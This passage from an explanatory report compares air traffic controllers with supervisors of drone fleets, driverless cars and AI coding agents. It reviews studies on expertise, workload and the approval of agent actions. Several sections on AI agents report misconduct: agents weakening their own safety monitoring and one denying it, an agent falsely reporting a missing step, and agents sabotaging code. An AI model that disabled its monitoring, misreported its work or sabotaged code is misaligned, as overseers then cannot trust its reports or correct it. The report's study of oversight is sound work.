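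This is some evidence that training helps people do several things at once, but the tasks did not involve supervising several vehicles. Someone who can track one target while watching gauges may still be poor at deciding which of six drones to check next. Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017), in *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions*, compared a total of 60 game players, private pilots and professional pilots, but on 21 decisions during a single simulated cargo flight. Ferraro, Mouloua and colleagues (2022), in *Gaming experience predicts UAS operator performance and workload*, used simulated search and rescue missions, which are closer to the work many drone operators do.

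Video game players may also have had quick reactions before they started gaming. Comparisons of controllers with trainees have the same selection problem. The players' better scores could help an employer choose recruits, but they don't show that gaming would improve anyone else's performance.

### Learning when to leave a robot alone

The clearest evidence on expertise comes from an experiment with only one robot. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 knew something about robotics or AI but not this simulator, and five were experts. Each person watched four recorded runs in which the robot eventually got stuck or made a poor choice, and could intervene once per run by giving the robot a point to head for. The researchers then simulated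 what the robot would have done next.

Novices stepped in earlier than the other groups. Experts gave the robot more time to recover on its own, and usually sent it away from the place where it had failed. The robot explored more of the tunnels after help from experts or intermediates than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference (p = .13).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
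| Effect of expertise on when people stepped in | Partial eta squared .10 (p = .006) |
| Differences in area explored between the three groups and the robot alone | Partial eta squared .085 (p = .036) |
| Average confidence out of 10: novices / intermediates / experts | 7.0 / 4.2 / 6.8 |

The partial eta squared means that expertise accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing that remained after setting aside the other factors in the analysis, a moderate effect. The p-values are probably too small because the tests treat each person's repeated runs as independent, as the FAA's 1992 analysis did. With four runs per person, the test statistic could be up to four times too large.

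Even so, the pattern fits the idea that experts learn which difficulties will pass. If novices interrupt a robot after 20 seconds when it could have worked alone for 50, they can supervise three robots instead of six, even if they give instructions as fast as an expert. They may also not realize that they interrupt too early, since the novices in this experiment were about as confident as the experts. However, only 19 of the 27 people rated their confidence.

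Allowing only one intervention may have exaggerated the experts' advantage. A novice who acted too early could not try again, whereas in real work a second instruction might fix the problem but would take more attention. Experts were not always right to act. In one of the four tunnels the robot did better alone than with human help, and after another run one expert remarked that the robot would probably have corrected itself.

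These experts held back from acting, but that doesn't show they had learned to neglect a robot safely, because with only one robot on the screen they could watch it the whole time. Someone with six robots has to look away and may look back too late. To test for safe neglect, researchers would have to give people several robots and record how long each one went unwatched and what happened to it. Experts who had learned safe neglect should look away for longer from robots that are working well, but not from those about to fail.

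Leaving a swarm (a group of robots that move together) alone can be useful. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) describes this as "neglect benevolence", which occurs because a swarm needs time to settle after one instruction before it is ready for the next. An anxious operator who keeps correcting the swarm may never let it settle. The best time for the next instruction is hard to calculate, but an operator can judge it roughly from the time since the last one and from whether the robots are together and heading the right way.

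### One person and a hundred drones

US rules require a waiver for one person to fly more than one small civil drone at a time. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components* describes a research review meant to help the FAA decide what abilities pilots would need if this requirement changed.

Some operators already supervise far more than the six in the example. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested six working pilots from the delivery company Wing on the company's own simulator. Each pilot worked one hour with a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air, and another with 80 to 100. In both sessions, other aircraft flew nearby and the weather changed. A program estimated the pilots' workload using data from wearable sensors, such as an eye tracker and a heart-rate monitor.

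Overall workload did not differ significantly between the conditions and generally stayed in the normal range. The pilots' situation awareness was good to very good throughout. Adams and colleagues conclude that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse.

Six pilots are too few to support that conclusion, because an experiment this small could easily miss a real increase in workload. Every pilot also did the busier session second, so practice in the first may have hidden some of the added difficulty. The experiment included no novices, so it cannot show whether the pilots' experience made 100 drones manageable.

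The pilots' results may owe more to the nature of the job than to their skill. The pilots spent most of their time looking at the display of other air traffic, and they were expected to pause operations in bad weather. A pilot can make that decision once for 100 drones as easily as for 25. This resembles the controllers' method of grouping aircraft, except that Wing's software handles much of the task of keeping the group manageable.

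*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, cites field studies by Adams and others for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The studies found that one person could supervise 100 robots of different types, but that person's workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

Workload can also be a misleading measure of how well people cope with a larger group. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), small increases in the number of drones left workload the same or lower, while small decreases tended to raise it. After large increases, the differences in workload disappeared, but performance seemed to get worse. An operator may report no extra effort with a much larger fleet while missing more of what happens in it.

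### Remote support for driverless cars

Driverless cars are the largest working example of a few people supporting many vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, although Waymo treats its exact ratios as confidential.

The number of cars on the road per agent is probably lower, since some of the fleet is always parked or charging. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. Assuming an average speed of 15 miles an hour, about 23 cars were moving for each agent.

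These agents start watching a car only when it sends a request for help, so they do not supervise 43 cars, or even 23, the way a controller supervises a sector. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, a request goes to any free agent with the right certification, who usually spends only seconds on it before returning to the pool. Pooling shortens the wait, because a car is held up only when every suitable agent is busy. But the agent has no earlier knowledge of the situation, whereas a controller has usually known about an aircraft since the handoff.

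Training can make agents faster and more accurate, and Waymo measures them on both. The time between requests depends mainly on the software, and Waymo reports that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved. If each agent supports more cars next year, the increase may have little to do with the agents' skill. Changes in the machine can also change the kind of work agents do. According to Motional's letter, about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 percent in 2026.

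Motional trains its agents for about 60 days, whereas certifying a controller takes years. A shorter course may be enough partly because a car can usually stop. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that if a truck's request goes unanswered, the truck will carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox reduces the number of robotaxis available when its agents are too busy, much as controllers hold aircraft outside a crowded sector. Both measures protect the agents from overload by making passengers or freight wait.

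Outsiders cannot work out the fan-out of these services. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, states that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their agents step in. It also describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies had all said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Counting cars per agent or seconds per request would not reveal such a mistake.

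## People supervising several AI agents

Remote assistants for driverless cars can wait for a car to signal that it needs help, but people who supervise AI agents often have to find problems that no agent has reported. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps and chooses its own actions. Most research on supervising agents concerns software developers, who use agents to write, run and test code. Many developers now run several agents at once, so they are the closest equivalent to a controller with a busy sector. Developers clearly hand over more work to agents as they gain experience, but the evidence that they also catch more mistakes is much weaker.

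### How habits change with experience

Anthropic studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, using records from the agent. According to the technology news site The Decoder, new users let the agent work without approving its individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

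Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The figures don't show whether experienced users step in at the right moments. Someone who interrupts 9 percent of steps could be stopping most of the agent's mistakes or mostly interrupting good work. People who gave up on the agent early never reached 750 sessions, so their absence may partly explain the change in the average. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's study, notes that Claude Code's default settings required users to approve every action, so some experienced users may just have changed a setting they had never liked.

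Approving every action is also weak evidence of careful supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests to take a single action, but rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. Most single actions are safe, so a high approval rate isn't necessarily a mistake. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers stopped it.

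The testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more approval requests. This decline happened within one session, so it doesn't show the effect of years of practice. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked through fastest, and nobody was risking their own project.

### Experience with agents and finding mistakes

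*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience helps people find an agent's mistakes. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct once, failed the automatic checks once, and once had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a requirement. In one task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill.

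| Group or round | Silent defects found and fixed |
|---|---|
| Beginner programmers (6 people) | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers (23 people) | 39% |
| Advanced programmers (7 people) | 57% |
| Everyone, first round | 28% |
| Everyone, second round | 51% |

Participants who rated themselves better programmers fixed more silent defects (p = .041), but those with more experience of AI agents did not. Neither result is firm. Programming skill was self-rated, and the highest and lowest fix rates come from few defects (advanced programmers fixed 8 of 14, and beginners 2 of 12). With 36 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit from experience with agents. But it doesn't support the idea that people learn to supervise agents just by delegating a lot to them.

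Participants went beyond the required checks of the agent's work in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of those 35, they didn't recognize what the evidence meant. They were also overconfident, as controllers were about the altitudes of climbing aircraft. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

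Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. At those speeds, a person who always fixed the defect would finish five or six tasks an hour, and one who never did would finish about ten. An employer who counted only finished tasks would conclude that the second person was the better supervisor.

### Running several agents at once

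Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran agents in parallel. Most worked with two to four at a time, most commonly three. The most they had run at once was usually between three and eight, although one person had also spread small, separate jobs across 20. They often discovered that an agent had stopped and was waiting for an answer, the same kind of delay that reduces the number of drones one person can handle.

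A person supervising even one coding agent can't read everything it writes while it works. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that coding agents produce about 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), whereas an adult reads about five. Someone who did nothing but read could therefore get through only between a ninth and a sixth of one agent's output in that time. Supervisors have to save effort even with a single agent, whereas controllers can give every aircraft full attention when traffic is light.

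Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 developers, 13 of whom had at least seven years of programming experience, how they supervise AI agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and mostly reviewed the results afterwards. Many treated the plan they had agreed with the agent as a guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed the rest. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations. They also suggest that live monitoring seemed optional because the developers gave agents small tasks. But people who rely on passing tests will miss any defects the tests don't catch, however experienced they are.

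A better display can help people keep more agents busy. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that helps plan tasks and shows which agents need attention, then had 16 developers work with and without it for up to 20 minutes each. With the dashboard, the developers completed 63 percent more tasks per minute and ran an average of 3.3 agents at their busiest point, compared with 2.3 without it. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

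The task left out code review, so the 63 percent gain measures delegation more than supervision. Developers took about 3.7 minutes per task without the dashboard and 2.2 minutes with it. If each task had also needed five minutes of review, the totals would have been 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and the gain would have been about 20 percent.

Supervising several agents may also be tiring. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, surveyed 1,488 US workers about mental fatigue from using or monitoring AI. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. According to Particle News' *AI brain fry emerges as oversight of multiple AI tools*, 14 percent of workers had experienced this fatigue, and these workers reported 39 percent more major errors. Workers felt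 most productive with three tools and less productive with more. These findings are self-reported and come from a single survey. The fatigue may have caused the errors, or a difficult job may have caused both.

### What takes the place of radar

A controller can stop paying attention to an aircraft for a while because it usually follows a predictable path and because radar measures its position without relying on the pilot. The displayed altitude comes from the aircraft's own instruments, which send it automatically. An AI agent may do the same task differently each time, and its supervisor often learns what it did from the agent's own summary.

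That summary can be false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that this happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents.

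A supervisor who believed the denial would have dismissed the agent as harmless. The agents had also interfered with a system people could use to check such answers. In air traffic control, this would be like a pilot disabling part of the radar and then denying it.

Errors in ordinary reports can also mislead a supervisor. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a logged coding session in which an agent reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected the file that contained the step. A supervisor who trusted the report might have spent time adding the step again.

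The closest substitutes for radar are records that the agent can't change, such as a list of edited files, a log of commands kept by a separate system, or tests that somebody else wrote. These cover only part of the work. A log can show that an agent edited the billing code, but not that it left out refunds. Some developers treat an unusually long run as a warning sign, but an agent that has misunderstood the task may finish on time.

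In one respect, agents can be safer to set aside than aircraft. A developer can have an agent work on a separate copy of the code, with no access to anything else, and review the result before using it. A mistake then does no harm until someone accepts it. Controllers can't separate aircraft this completely, because aircraft share the same airspace and can't stop in midair.

### Grouping, local knowledge and feedback

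Supervisors of agents can also prevent many conflicts between them by arranging the work before starting them, whereas a controller has to find the conflicts in whatever traffic arrives. Six agents form 15 pairs, and the two agents in any pair could interfere with each other, for instance by editing the same file. Eleven of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed divided the work to avoid this.

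Grouping also works best when the same kinds of event keep recurring. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers and used what they learned to analyze public discussions among developers. In those discussions, developers described putting more effort into planning, having other agents do some of the supervision, and turning guidance they often repeated into reusable instructions. A reusable instruction applies one correction to every later task of the same type, but any mistake in it affects all of those tasks too. Projects full of unfamiliar work also offer few chances to reuse instructions.

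Local knowledge is harder to build when the agents keep changing. A controller's routes and terrain may stay much the same for years. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that it helps to know what an agent usually gets right and wrong, but a new model can make that knowledge outdated. The way people supervise agents can change just as quickly. In August 2026, six months after its study of approval habits, Anthropic began replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, and within weeks skill at judging those requests became less useful to many people.

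Knowledge of the subject should last longer than experience with agents, which would explain why programming skill predicted who fixed silent defects and agent experience did not. Some developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they trusted the agent when it used a programming language or library they didn't know, because they couldn't judge its work.

People with subject knowledge can also catch mistakes that agents miss. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. Between 8 and 18 percent of all corrections came from the person catching errors in the agents' work. Agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense.

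Feedback may be the largest difference between the two jobs. Automatic alarms soon alert US en route controllers when two aircraft have lost separation. A defect in code might not cause trouble for months, and somebody else might then fix it without telling the person who approved it. Supervisors can therefore keep repeating a mistake while becoming more confident.

After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their first-round results, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. But everyone saw their results, so the improvement could have come from practice alone. Participants may also have realized that the tasks contained traps. One said that failing a task had made them suspect this and check more thoroughly.

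The effect of a warning may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. If the pattern is real, supervisors would need regular reminders that agents make mistakes.

### What training could borrow from controllers

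The research on controllers suggests several things to teach people who supervise agents, but almost none of them has evidence from tests with agents.

| Practice | Tested as training for supervisors of agents? |
|---|---|
| Sorting work by importance | Untested |
| Recognizing early signs of overload | Untested |
| Rules for postponing or refusing work | Untested |
| Practicing with a light load first | Untested |
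| Showing people the errors they missed | Partly tested, without a comparison group |

People don't always think to sort the work before checking it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by regrading every test themselves. Participants later proposed focusing on a subset, such as tests with no points or full points, or tests that a student failed by only a few points. Checking only extreme scores saves a lot of work, but it is less safe than regrading everything because the AI's worst mistakes may be elsewhere.

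Supervisors of AI agents could reasonably sort tasks by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it. Anthropic's researchers rated harm from 0 to 10, giving 0 to actions such as overwriting a temporary file, 7 to deleting records from a working database, and 10 to leaking all of a company's source code. An instructor could give trainees 20 finished tasks, some with hidden defects, and only enough time to check five thoroughly. The score should depend on the harm they prevented, because otherwise a trainee who found five trivial defects could beat one who found the only serious one.

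Signs of overload might include leaving agents' questions unanswered, approving work without reading it, or forgetting what an agent was supposed to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes training people to recognize fatigue and rotating them to keep them attentive. But people may not notice their own decline. An employer could measure it by occasionally planting a harmless error and recording whether the supervisor catches it, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

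Postponing work should be easier with agents than with aircraft because most agents can wait. Suppose agents finish six tasks an hour and each task takes 11 minutes to review properly. The supervisor then has 66 minutes of work every hour and falls 48 minutes behind over an eight-hour day, unless the reviews get shorter. At five tasks an hour, there is no backlog. A simple rule would be to start nothing new while finished work is waiting for review. Controllers sometimes do something similar when they refuse a handoff, but then somebody else has to handle the aircraft.

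Trainees could practice with a light load by supervising one agent and checking its work closely before adding a second. They would learn to recognize its mistakes while they still had time to look for them. They might also need to do some of the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of automation weakens the skills people need to supervise it. Controllers have less of this problem because they still give most of the instructions themselves.

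### The case for better tools or fewer agents

Anthropic's experiment is the best argument against relying on training. An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent, and the check didn't get worse as sessions grew longer. The testers stopped only six commands that the check would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 percent.

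Training would have to make people more than six times as good to match this. Showing participants their results may have nearly doubled the share of silent defects they fixed, but the same improvement would raise the testers' rate from 13.6 percent to only about 25 percent. Training also takes time and has to reach every user, whereas a company can add a tool to its product in a single update. Participants in the dashboard study completed more tasks after a five-minute video and a brief trial.

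Tools that only warn people are less promising. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent missed sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. When a monitor warned them, 56 percent still accepted it. Anthropic's check was more effective partly because it blocks the action without relying on someone to read a warning.

Anthropic's comparison warrants caution because the company was testing its own product and the experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how many safe ones the check would have blocked. Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 2.4 percent of the suspicious sessions that used the check and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval, but users chose which to use, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

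A more basic limit is that the check looks for dangerous actions, so it would miss code that doesn't handle refunds. Someone has to know what the program should do to notice the omission. Tests and other agents can find some of these mistakes, but only if the person who sets them up has thought of the right requirements. Tools are therefore more useful for handling routine permissions, while training in the subject helps more when a supervisor has to judge whether the work is right.

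Running fewer agents is the simplest remedy, because it gives the supervisor more time for each one without new technology or training. A person with three agents can give each one 20 minutes an hour, compared with 10 minutes each if there are six. But lack of time is only part of the problem. The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had only one agent and still failed to fix 43 of 71 silent defects.
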